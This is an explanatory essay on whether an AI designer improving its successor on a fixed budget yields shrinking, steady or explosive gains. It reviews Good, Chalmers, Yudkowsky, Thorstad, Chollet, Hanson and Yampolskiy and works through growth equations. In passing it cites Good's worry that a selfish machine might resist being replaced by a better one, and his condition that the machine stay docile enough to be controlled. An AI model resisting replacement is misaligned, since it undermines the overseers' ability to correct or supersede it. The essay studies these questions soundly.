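# Recursive self-improvement on a fixed budget: how an AI designer's gains scale with its own capability

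## What does it mean for an AI to improve itself on a fixed budget?

In recursive self-improvement, each improved AI system helps produce the next improvement. The idea was hypothetical when the British statistician I. J. Good set it out in the 1960s, but AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments for later models. Some people who study self-improvement expect AI capability to escalate rapidly in an "intelligence explosion", while others expect the gains to shrink each round until they hardly matter. Much of the disagreement is about how much more a better AI designer achieves with the same resources.

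Suppose an AI system with a capability of 100 gets one month and 1,000 chips, and uses them to build a system with a capability of 110. The first system is the designer and the second is its successor. The successor then becomes the designer, with another month and the same 1,000 chips. Does it add 5, 10, 11 or 15 to the capability of 110?

Suppose an AI with capability 100 designs a successor with capability 110, which then designs the next system on the same budget. If the successor adds 5, the gains are shrinking even though the designers are getting better. If it adds 10, the extra capability either made no difference or was just enough to offset a harder problem. If it adds 11, the gain is ten per cent again. If it adds 15, a designer that is 10 per cent more capable has made an improvement that is 50 per cent larger.

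The month, the chips, and whatever data and human help go with them make up the budget. One round, from designer to working successor, is a step. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, capability after the next step is A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n)), where f is the gain that a designer of capability A(n) achieves. Strictly, f depends on the budget as well. Had the second designer received 2,000 chips, a gain of 15 would say little about the designer, which is the reason for holding the budget still. The example stipulates that f(100) is 10, and the dispute is about the shape of f from there on, since that shape decides whether repeated steps add up to linear, exponential or faster growth. (The number 100 stands in for some score of skill at designing AI systems. Nobody has an agreed score of that kind.)

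### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He held that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes this passage, including the condition.

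The first half of Good's argument looks sound. People built the machine, and it is better than people at building machines, so it can presumably build one better than itself. But each machine can be better than the last without causing an explosion. If capability goes from 100 to 110, 115 and 117.5, with each gain half the previous one, it never reaches 120. Good needed a premise about the size of the gains to predict an explosion, and he supplied none. He comes close to admitting this in his abstract, where he says that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

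*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier essay by Good (1962), comes nearer to the missing premise. Good imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby and supposed that a "further small percentage increase in cost" would raise it to that of the baby Newton. He was claiming that, near the human level, a little more spending buys much more intelligence. People would then teach the machine its own construction and ask it for "a far more economical and larger machine". A larger successor presumably runs on more hardware than its designer did, so a fixed budget allows only the "more economical" half of the request.

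The same essay contains doubts that the famous paragraph leaves out. In a note, Good wondered whether a brain above a certain number of neurons would be impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can be too large, though he found other explanations of human limits more acceptable. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought it "odds on" that it has none. By an "explosive" development in science he meant one far faster than any before it, which doesn't commit him to a particular growth curve.

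*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) turns the gap into a research question by asking what returns an AI gets when it puts its cognitive gains back into improving cognition. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear pile, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the earlier example, the closest equivalent to k is the ratio of the second gain to the first, which is 0.5, 1, 1.1 or 1.5. Yudkowsky names three live positions in the debate, the "intelligence fizzle" (k below 1), "intelligence combustion" (k slightly above 1) and the "intelligence explosion" (k well above 1), and defends the last. Economists have since challenged Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points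 out that even an AI that can do all the research might not set off an explosion, if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. The paper also uses "intelligence explosion" more strictly than Good did, to mean capability that goes to infinity in finite time.

### What a designer can change, and how fast

An AI system has many parts, and a designer could work on any of them. The quickest part to change is the harness, or scaffold, which is the ordinary program around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a record of what it has done so far. The weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, come next, and a designer could adjust them with further training. The designer could also rewrite the training code so that the next model is ready sooner or is more capable. It could design better chips for existing factories to make, or new processes for making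 chips. Or it could build a new system from scratch.

Good noted a difference between the last option and the others in 1962. He wrote that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, and he proposed avoiding this problem by letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing. The gains are calculated the same way whether the designer alters itself or builds something new, so "successor" here covers both cases.

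The time a step takes varies enormously with the part being improved. Ord calls this the generation time and puts it at seconds for a better scaffold, months for a better pretraining process (the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of data), and decades for a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints today's most advanced chips. A one-month budget therefore limits both the amount of work and the kinds of improvement that are possible. The designer in the example can rewrite its scaffold many times and can probably retrain a model of modest size, but it cannot build a chip factory.

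The fastest kinds of self-improvement may also run out of gains soonest. Ord expects a fixed agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold to improve somewhat and then very little, since the model inside never changes. If he is right, a designer that changes only its scaffold should see its gains fall from 10 to 5 and keep falling, regardless of what happens to designers that can train new models. An answer of "11" or "15" for one kind of change does not carry over to another.

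Some useful work is only part of a step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives each new model it releases some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the exercise as a miniature version of an experimental research loop. A faster training program can contribute to a step, but the step is complete only when a person or an AI has used the program to produce a system that can itself take over as designer.

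### What goes into a step

"One month and 1,000 chips" sounds like two inputs. There are at least six:

- Research labour, the work of thinking up changes, coding them and making sense of the results. People or AI systems can do it, and where AI does it the labour itself consumes computing power, which the literature calls inference compute.
- Experimental compute, for trying ideas out, usually on a smaller scale than the final system.
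- Training compute, for producing the successor once the design is ready.
- Data, meaning the text, problems and feedback from which the successor learns.
- Elapsed time. Some experiments and training runs take days or weeks however clever the designer is.
- Human judgement about which problems deserve attention and which results deserve trust.

The 1,000 chips have to cover the first three. For example, the designer might run on 400 chips, use 400 for experiments and keep 200 for training its successor. Using more chips to run the designer leaves fewer for experiments, and a better designer may want a different split from its predecessor's.

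The division also shows where a better designer could fail to help. Cunningham and colleagues ask how far the inputs are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the others. If AI capability and experimental compute are strong complements, the designer of 110 has better ideas than the designer of 100 but can't test them any faster. If they are not, it can make up for scarce experiments by choosing them well. The designer of 110 also inherits a better system and perhaps its predecessor's notes, but the predecessor has already made the improvements that a designer of 100 could find in a month. The remaining improvements may therefore be harder to find, and the set-up doesn't determine whether this outweighs the designer's greater capability.

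Human judgement is the input that people most easily forget to hold fixed. Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (code, infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). It reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its choice of goals. While those gaps remain, each step of improvement needs people, so the budget has to include a set number of their hours. Those hours can become the limit, and Anthropic expects code review to be the bottleneck if its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. A designer that writes twice as much code as its predecessor may then produce no larger gain with the same reviewers.

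### Better, faster or more

Suppose that each of the 400 chips reserved for thinking runs one copy of the designer, and that the first month's work goes entirely into efficiency. The successor thinks no better than its designer but needs about 9 per cent less computing power per unit of thought. The same chips can now run about 440 copies, or 400 copies that each think ten per cent faster. If the first month's work had gone into quality instead, the chips would run 400 copies of a successor that has ideas its designer would never have had.

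On paper, doubling the number of researchers adds as much labour as doubling their speed. In practice, researchers who work side by side duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate, so twice as many of them get less than twice as much done. Yudkowsky includes an extreme version of this among the arguments he collects for the fizzle. In it, millions of AIs on the level of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one of them, so each tenfold increase in their number adds the same fixed amount. Speed avoids the duplication and helps with reasoning in which each thought depends on the one before, but it doesn't shorten experiments. Better thinking could in principle relieve both problems, since a designer with good judgement might skip fifty experiments that a worse one would have run, but it is by far the hardest of these changes to quantify.

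Perhaps for that reason, much of the recent mathematical work leaves it out. As Ord explains, these models often let A stand for computational efficiency and take total AI labour to be the number of chips times A. Doubling efficiency then doubles the research workforce on the same hardware. He calls the result a labour explosion, or an efficiency explosion, and regards it as something like a lower bound, because at every point the AI could also have worked on becoming more intelligent. That seems fair, but it means that much of the formal literature describes what happens when there are more copies of the first designer, while Good was asking about a designer cleverer than the first.

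### How much of the work must the AI do?

Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that people, including the companies building AI systems, use "recursive self-improvement" to mean quite different things. In the loose sense, the term covers any contribution of AI to improving AI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Fortune that people have done this for years by using one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Cunningham and colleagues object that a definition as loose as "a technology that contributes to its own improvement" would fit almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Anthropic uses the term strictly, only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that nobody has achieved this yet.

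The research institute Epoch AI grades the degree of AI involvement on a scale that Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. It runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic placed 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026 and none at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AL5 would require the AI to identify a problem, work out what to do, build and test a solution, and deploy it.

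Other definitions are based on the result rather than the division of labour. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, defines recursive self-improvement as improving one's own ability to make improvements, and adds that each step will then yield exponentially more than the one before. The first part is reasonable, but the second assumes an answer to the question of how gains scale. A designer can become better at improving itself and still make only a small gain if the next problem is harder.

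From here on, "recursive self-improvement" is used in the wide sense, which is more useful for asking about gains. It means any process in which each improved AI system helps to produce the next improvement, whether people do nearly all of the work or none of it, and whether the gains grow, hold steady or die out. Ord uses the term in much the same way. Full automation is one special case, and "designer" can mean an AI system alone or a team of people with AI. A drawback of the wide sense is that gains are harder to attribute when people do part of the work. A second gain of 15 may be due to the people as much as to the AI, and crediting the AI requires knowing what the same people would have achieved with the old system.

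## Does a more intelligent designer make proportionately larger improvements?

Good gave no reason to expect each gain to be as large as the last. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out 45 years later that Good's argument depends on the assumption that a more intelligent designer is a proportionately better one.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sorts machines into three grades. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will soon be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. He qualifies each with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a disaster,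 unwillingness or deliberate prevention.

One of Chalmers's arguments for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should be able to produce it too. For the second, he argues that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend, such as a learning algorithm they can keep improving. Copying a human brain in software would not qualify on its own, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. The explosion comes from the third premise, which he supports by induction. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the gap in intelligence between them. If every system in the series can create another that is more intelligent by at least δ, the series eventually reaches AI++.

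Apart from definitions and logic, the induction relies only on the claim that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can build something significantly more intelligent than anything that creator could have built. Chalmers generalises this claim into the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

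"Proportionate" could mean two things here, depending on whether δ is a difference or a ratio. A difference of 10 points gives the series 100, 110, 120, 130, while a ratio of 1.1 gives 100, 110, 121, 133, so the second gain is 10 points in the first series and 11 in the second. Chalmers starts with the difference but suggests a ratio to ensure that enough steps add up to superintelligence. His formal version uses the ratio throughout. Let G(x) be the amount of some capacity that system x has, and G′(x) the highest G among the systems that x can create. The thesis is then that G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b) whenever a has more of the capacity than b. If people can create a system with δ times their own G, that system can create one with at least δ times its own G, and so on.

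This version of the thesis is narrower than the word "always" suggests. Chalmers needs it to hold only for one type of system, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase in G and each step adds 10 per cent, 49 steps are enough. G could also be something other than intelligence, such as programming ability, provided that a high enough level of it also produces the abilities people care about.

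The definition sets no budget, however, so G′(x) covers whatever x is able to create, no matter how long that takes. Chalmers gets the word "soon" from a separate assumption about faster hardware. He treats resource shortages as defeaters, though he admits that the line between lacking resources and lacking a capacity is blurry. If each step is limited to one month and 1,000 chips, the thesis has to include that limit, and G′(x) has to mean the best system x can create within it. This makes the thesis a stronger claim, because a designer on a fixed budget can't make up for a harder problem by working longer.

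### Chalmers on what could go wrong

Chalmers groups the possible failures into three classes. In the first, a structural obstacle, no capacity amplifies itself. In the second, a correlation obstacle, a capacity does amplify itself but other abilities don't improve with it. Programming ability might rise sharply, for example, while the ability to do science stays the same. In the third, a manifestation obstacle, the systems have the capacity but never use it. He thinks manifestation obstacles are the most serious, and that the most likely one is a lack of motivation.

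On a fixed budget, the structural obstacles matter most, and Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the worst of them. In his example, a 10 per cent increase in capability leads to a 5 per cent increase, then a 2.5 per cent increase, and so on until capability levels off.

He defends the thesis against this possibility in only a few lines. If anything, he writes, a 10 per cent increase in the relevant capacities should bring breakthroughs and a next increase well above 10 per cent. Even among humans, he argues, a fairly small difference in design ability separates Alan Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who would design "nothing of importance". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, and that it cannot support a claim about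 a long run of later steps. He also points out that the argument shifts from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. It also isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, and if they couldn't, the example includes no successor that takes over the design work. Thorstad seems right on all of these points, which leave the thesis unsupported but don't show that it is false.

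### Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution

Yudkowsky has more evidence than one example, but he first gives a formula that favors his opponents. Suppose an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gets back only log(w), because on many computing problems each equal gain takes several times as much work as the last. If it reinvests the return, it gets log(w + log(w)), then log(w + log(w + log(w))), and so on. With w = 100 and natural logarithms, the returns are 4.605, 4.650 and 4.651, and after that they barely rise, so reinvesting makes almost no difference.

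Yudkowsky contrasts this picture with the history of human evolution. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors over millions of years, while its own methods stayed essentially the same. If returns had been falling steeply, each improvement should have taken far longer than the one before, but he sees no sign of that. By his figures, the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years and the change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* about 1.8 million, and brain size grew roughly linearly or a little faster over the whole period.

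Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, which could have hidden falling returns, but he uses population genetics to argue that returns did not fall a great deal. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of size N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. For an advantage of 3 per cent among 500,000 individuals, the chance is about 6 per cent and the wait is about 875 generations. If the advantage of each new mutation had shrunk a great deal, most of the mutations would have died out and the rest would have spread too slowly to produce the change seen in the fossils. He allows an exception if people competed for mates by seeming clever, because a tiny mental improvement could then bring a large gain in offspring, and fitness would overstate the improvement in thinking.

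The stretch from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short to plausibly be a very hard evolutionary step that our ancestors passed by luck. Luck may still explain why intelligence seems to have evolved easily, since nobody exists to observe the worlds where it didn't evolve. Yudkowsky compares this to a crowd of lockpickers who have five hours to open five very hard locks. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, whatever its real difficulty. Likewise, if our ancestors passed several very hard steps by luck, we couldn't tell from the timing how hard each one was, but we would expect the steps to be widely spaced.

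Yudkowsky then considers an AI that redesigns itself. Natural selection worked on brains from the outside at a steady rate, whereas this AI would apply its own intelligence, which would increase as it improved itself. If natural selection made steady progress, a designer that keeps getting smarter should make progress at an increasing rate. He therefore expects any particular self-improving mind either to stall early, as all the AI systems of 2013 did, or to start improving rapidly, with only a narrow range of cases in between.

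The argument also depends on the problem being no harder for human engineers than it was for evolution. This seems plausible, since engineers can plan ahead and evolution can't. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, for example, because the half-finished versions are no use. Yudkowsky admits that the work could be easier for engineers at every stage and still have its difficulty spread differently across the stages. Building an AI on the level of *Homo erectus* might take 80 years, and getting from there to the human level another 90. He would be "astonished" by this, mainly because he considers such irregularities improbable in advance rather than because the fossil evidence rules them out.

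### If intelligence is hard

A LessWrong user called DragonGod suspects the opposite. *The Hard Intelligence Hypothesis and Its Bearing on Succession Induced Foom* sets out a semi-formal model of an AI that builds its own successor. Assuming intelligence can be measured, DragonGod argues that succession can produce a "foom" (a very fast intelligence explosion) only if improvements grow superlinearly with the designer's intelligence over some substantial range, so that a designer twice as intelligent makes more than twice the improvement. If intelligence is hard enough, every kind of resource brings sublinear returns, and no route leads to a fast takeoff.

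DragonGod's test is stricter than Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Gains of 10 at a capability of 100 and 11 at 110 are proportional to capability, so they satisfy the thesis but fail the test. A gain of 15 at 110 would pass both. The stricter test makes sense if all steps take the same time, since equal percentage gains on a fixed schedule produce only exponential growth. If better designers also finish sooner, proportional gains may be enough.

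DragonGod asks the other side to show that intelligence isn't this hard. Yudkowsky's best answer is that nobody knows a reason why the difficulty should jump just past the human level, and that human minds look far from optimal (most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads). This is a fair reply to anyone who predicts such a jump, but it is weaker if the difficulty has been rising at a gradually increasing rate all along, which would support DragonGod's argument equally well.

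Thorstad explains why there might be such a slope. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first and the remaining ones are harder to catch. Research on drugs and computer chips has become harder in this way, and he sees no reason why research on AI should be different. Having a machine do the research wouldn't solve the problem, because the easy discoveries would still run out. He doesn't think this prevents a few quick improvements. But even a small decline in research productivity becomes a large one when it compounds over many steps, and Chalmers's induction requires many steps.

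A defender of Chalmers can agree that improvements get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, but reply that each designer is more capable than the last. Thorstad more or less concedes this in a footnote, where he explains that diminishing productivity concerns what a fixed amount of research input yields, and is compatible with AI researchers having more intelligence and better memories. So his objection shows that the task gets harder, but not that it gets harder faster than the designers get better.

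Thorstad has two further objections that bear on a fixed budget. The first is that an algorithm is limited by its slowest part. If nine-tenths of the work can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Yudkowsky would reply that a rational agent, unlike a pile of uranium, looks for ways around an obstacle. Presumably it would, but doing so would use some of the same month and the same chips. The second objection is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best circuits grew about 33 million times in 50 years, and Thorstad doubts that anyone wants to call computers 33 million times more intelligent. The hardware in a fixed budget doesn't grow, but a more efficient successor gets more thinking out of it, so the objection does count against gains in efficiency.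 It applies less to better ideas, which Yudkowsky expects to matter more anyway, since humans dominate the planet without having the fastest neurons.

### If the limit is somewhere else

The AI researcher François Chollet doubts that a better mind would get to use its abilities, which the objections so far assume. He published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017, and Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces his summary of it. Chollet argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain is one piece of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He says that the environment is the bottleneck at present, and that most human intelligence resides in civilisation and not in brains. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but argues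 that it typically doesn't explode, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

Chollet disputes the first step of the proportionality thesis, that a better mind makes a better designer. A fixed budget strengthens his objection, because the chips, data and experiments are the designer's environment and the budget holds them constant. Yudkowsky responded within two weeks in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that gives its owners almost supernatural control over their surroundings. Yudkowsky called this a good description of how a human looks to a chimpanzee, and added that the civilisation of 2017 would look like magic to someone from 1517.

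The comparison with chimpanzees is the better of the two. Humans and chimpanzees started in much the same kind of environment, and only humans built laboratories, so a difference in brains must have mattered a great deal at some point. The comparison with 1517 shows that huge gaps in capability are possible, but human brains hardly changed in those five centuries. The gap came from accumulated knowledge and equipment, as Chollet would expect. Neither comparison shows how much a better mind achieves in one month with the equipment it already has.

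The economist Robin Hanson disputes a different premise, that each system in the series is mainly the work of the one before. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of the scenario he rejects, in which a small team with a single AI system and few resources finds one big innovation in AI architecture and races ahead. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson says that very large single advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities of all kinds and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A technology with all three properties should be rarer still. In another passage, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he explains that economic growth is steady because single innovations are "typically tiny compared to the world economy".

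If Hanson is right, most of the improvement in the next system comes from thousands of other people and machines. He still expects fast growth, and Yudkowsky reports that Hanson has predicted a world economy that doubles in a month to a year. A civilisation of designers might satisfy the proportionality thesis even if no single designer does.

Yudkowsky replies that this depends on how easily improvements spread. China can grow faster than Australia because it imports knowledge that others have already produced. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, so they fell further behind. If AI systems are too different to exchange improvements, or if the returns are so large that the leader finishes before anyone can copy it, one system could pull away. He still expects this, but he finds Hanson's picture more credible after seeing open-source chess programs improve faster because their developers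 shared ideas. The disagreement affects how to interpret any measured gain, because if a designer with 1,000 chips can also download everyone else's discoveries, part of its gain comes from their work.

### Arguments from physics and logic

In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy collects arguments that self-improvement must eventually stop or cannot start. The least controversial come from physics. The speed of light, quantum noise and the supply of matter and energy limit computation, and so presumably intelligence. Such a limit defeats the proportionality thesis if the thesis has to hold forever. Chalmers accepts the limit but sees little reason to think that human minds are near it, and his argument only requires it to be high enough to allow superintelligence.

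Yampolskiy also offers a proof by contradiction, which starts with a program that cannot solve some problem X. If the program could rewrite itself into one that solves X, it could already solve X, since the rewriting would be part of its solution. It therefore cannot rewrite itself this way, and Yampolskiy concludes that no agent can produce a more intelligent one.

The proof works only if "can solve" covers everything a program might eventually do after rebuilding itself. The contradiction disappears on a fixed budget, because a designer that can't solve X in a month may be able to spend that month building a successor that solves X in the next one. People have done something like this with chess by writing programs that beat every human player.

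Yampolskiy derives a subtler limit from a proof by Mahoney about algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. In a series where each program writes the next, the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n, because one can recreate it from the first program and the number n, which takes only about log n digits to write down. He concludes that such a series could gain very little knowledge. This seems right for a program that receives no outside information, but a designer that runs experiments and trains on data takes in new information at every step. A short program can also be very capable, as Yampolskiy assumes elsewhere in the paper when he predicts that the most intelligent systems will shrink towards the smallest program with their level of ability.

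Yampolskiy's practical worries are harder to dismiss. A designer has to test its successor, and Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program is, for example, very intelligent. He grants that the theorem doesn't apply to programs built for a known purpose, but nobody has worked out how to test intelligence greater than one's own, and undetected errors may accumulate over generations. If a designer can't tell good successors from bad ones, its extra intelligence is partly wasted.

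### Ability against difficulty

Yampolskiy also briefly asks whether a more advanced system will improve faster because it is more capable, or a beginner will improve faster because it has more easy improvements left to make. Most of this debate depends on the answer. Both effects can operate at once. The gain at each step is the amount of useful design work the designer can do on its budget, divided by the work needed for each unit of improvement at its current level of capability. Thorstad discusses a formula of this form from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where the rate of improvement is "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance".

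Suppose, for simplicity, that ability grows as A^m and difficulty as A^n, where A is the designer's capability. The gain is then proportional to A^(m−n). If the two exponents are equal, the designer of 110 adds 10, just as the designer of 100 did. If m exceeds n by 1, it adds 11. If m exceeds n by only a half, it adds about 10.5, which is more than 10 but only 9.5 per cent of 110. A designer can therefore outpace the growing difficulty and still fall short of the proportionality thesis. (A second gain of 15 would need m to exceed n by more than 4, so it would look more like a lucky breakthrough than a regular law.)

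Bostrom assumes a lead of 2, with ability rising in proportion to intelligence and difficulty falling as intelligence rises. He defends the falling difficulty by citing Moore's law, supposing that computing capacity kept doubling while design effort stayed roughly constant. Thorstad answers that the effort behind each doubling of chip capacity rose many times over, so the difficulty was rising. This refutes Bostrom's inference, but it doesn't tell us either exponent for AI. The chip designers of 2014 were about as intelligent as those of 1971, so the history of chips can't show what more intelligent designers would have achieved.

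We can't find the missing number by introspection. It is much easier to imagine cleverer versions of ourselves solving the problems that defeat us now than to imagine the problems that would defeat them, which their successors would have to solve. We therefore tend to notice the growth in ability and overlook the difficulty. Yampolskiy's remark that a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works is a useful corrective. He suggests that understanding oneself may take exponentially more intelligence as one becomes more complex, but he doesn't estimate how much more.

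Evidence from highly intelligent people doesn't settle the question either. *My Superintelligence Skepticism* points out that adults with a high IQ typically don't get smarter over time, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence. But as Yudkowsky stresses, people have never been able to enlarge their brains or change how their neurons work, so their failure to improve may show only that they lacked the means.

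The evolutionary record has the same gap as the history of chips. Natural selection was the designer, and Yudkowsky's argument relies on its having stayed equally skilled throughout. At best, then, the fossils are evidence of how hard it was to improve brains. They don't show whether *Homo erectus* would have been better than *Australopithecus* at redesigning brains, or by how much, because neither tried. Yudkowsky fills the gap by assuming that a mind's own intelligence would do the work that selection did, which is a reasonable guess but doesn't come from the record.

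The fossil record is inconclusive even about difficulty. Fossils preserve brain volume, but Yudkowsky himself attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms. Nobody knows how strongly selection favoured intelligence in each period, and the slope depends on what one assumes. The record also ends at the human level, which leaves open how difficulty changes beyond it. Thorstad considers sustained rapid growth implausible from the outset, while Yudkowsky starts from different expectations. This evidence gives neither a strong reason to change his mind. To estimate the ratio, someone would have to give designers of different ability the same problem and the same budget, and compare what they build.

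## When do repeated improvements add up to linear, exponential or faster growth?

Even without knowing how ability and difficulty compare, we can work out where each possibility leads. Suppose capability again starts at 100 and goes through ten steps of equal length. If every designer adds 10, capability reaches 200. If every designer adds 10 per cent, it reaches about 259. If the first designer adds 10 and each later gain is half the one before, it reaches 119.98, just short of the limit of 120.

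Starting from 100, adding 10 at each step gives 200 after ten steps and 600 after fifty, while adding 10 per cent gives about 259 and 11,700. Capability can grow without limit even if the gains keep shrinking. For example, if the nth gain is 10/n, the gains are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on. Capability then passes 120 at the fourth step and 200 at step 12,367. If each gain is instead half the one before, the gains also begin with 10 and 5, but capability never reaches 120.

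### Effort divided by difficulty

To turn such series into curves, most authors start from a rule for the rate of improvement. Bostrom's rule, for example, sets the rate equal to optimization power (effort) divided by recalcitrance (difficulty). *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, notes that this equation is true by definition. The curve it produces therefore depends entirely on what one assumes about effort and difficulty.

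People supply some of the effort and the system supplies the rest. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. Suppose the AI supplies a tenth of the effort, and people working a fixed number of hours supply the rest. If the AI becomes 10 per cent better at design, the total effort rises by only 1 per cent, so if the difficulty stays the same, a first gain of 10 is followed by a second gain of 10.1. If the AI supplies all the effort, the second gain is 11.

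The guide makes a similar calculation for Google. If Google's staff spent 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, making its search engine 10 per cent faster would save 0.05 per cent of their working time, and Google would make its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. So a growth curve can look almost straight for a long time because the AI does little of the work, then bend upwards when it does most of it.

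Bostrom expects recalcitrance to be low for an AI near the human level, partly because such an AI could read the whole internet or run on more hardware. In the discussion beneath the guide, one participant objects that developers would probably have made these easy improvements before reaching that level, which seems right given how engineers work in practice.

Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, simplifies the rule by looking only at what happens after crossover. The optimization power is then the system's own intelligence, and the one thing left to assume is how recalcitrance changes. If it stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to intelligence and growth is exponential. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and progress is steady. If it falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the rate rises with the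 square of intelligence, which then reaches infinity at a finite date. Hoffman covers all of these cases with a single exponent. With A for capability, his formula is:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the rate of improvement, k sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent. The exponent plays the same role as m − n, the lead of ability over difficulty, but describes improvement per unit of time rather than per step. Growth is linear if p is 0, polynomial (such as the square or cube of time) if p is between 0 and 1, and exponential if p is 1. If p is above 1, the model has a finite-time singularity, meaning that capability passes every finite level before a fixed date. Hoffman leaves out negative values of p, for which growth keeps slowing but never stops. If p is −1, for example, capability grows roughly as the square root of time.

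Hoffman also has a model in which the AI divides its effort between improving its software, S, and earning money to buy hardware, H. Intelligence is S^a × H^b, and growth is polynomial if a + b is below 1, exponential if it equals 1, and singular if it is above 1. If a and b are both 0.6, the sum is 1.2 and the model has a singularity. But if the AI is limited to a fixed 1,000 chips, only the software can improve, so growth depends on a alone and is polynomial. A singularity on fixed hardware would need a to be above 1.

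### Solving the equation

We can solve dA/dt = kA^p by dividing both sides by A^p and integrating. If A starts at 1 and k = 1, the solution is A(t) = [1 + (1 − p)t]^(1/(1 − p)), or e^t when p = 1.

| Growth exponent p | A(t) | At t = 0.5 | At t = 0.9 | At t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| 1 | e^t | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 2.00 | 10.00 | infinite |

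A different k would stretch or squeeze the time axis without changing the type of curve. When p is 2, most of the growth comes near the end. Capability reaches 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and 1,000 at t = 0.999.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. Moravec (2003) shows in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that an exponent of (n + 1)/n puts the singularity at t = n, so an exponent of 1.1 puts it at t = 10 and an exponent of 1.01 at t = 100. Any exponent above 1 eventually produces a singularity, but if the exponent is just above 1, growth stays close to exponential for a long time first.

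An exponent of 2 can come from simple assumptions. In Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), each fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers instead create all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then speed grows at a rate proportional to its square.

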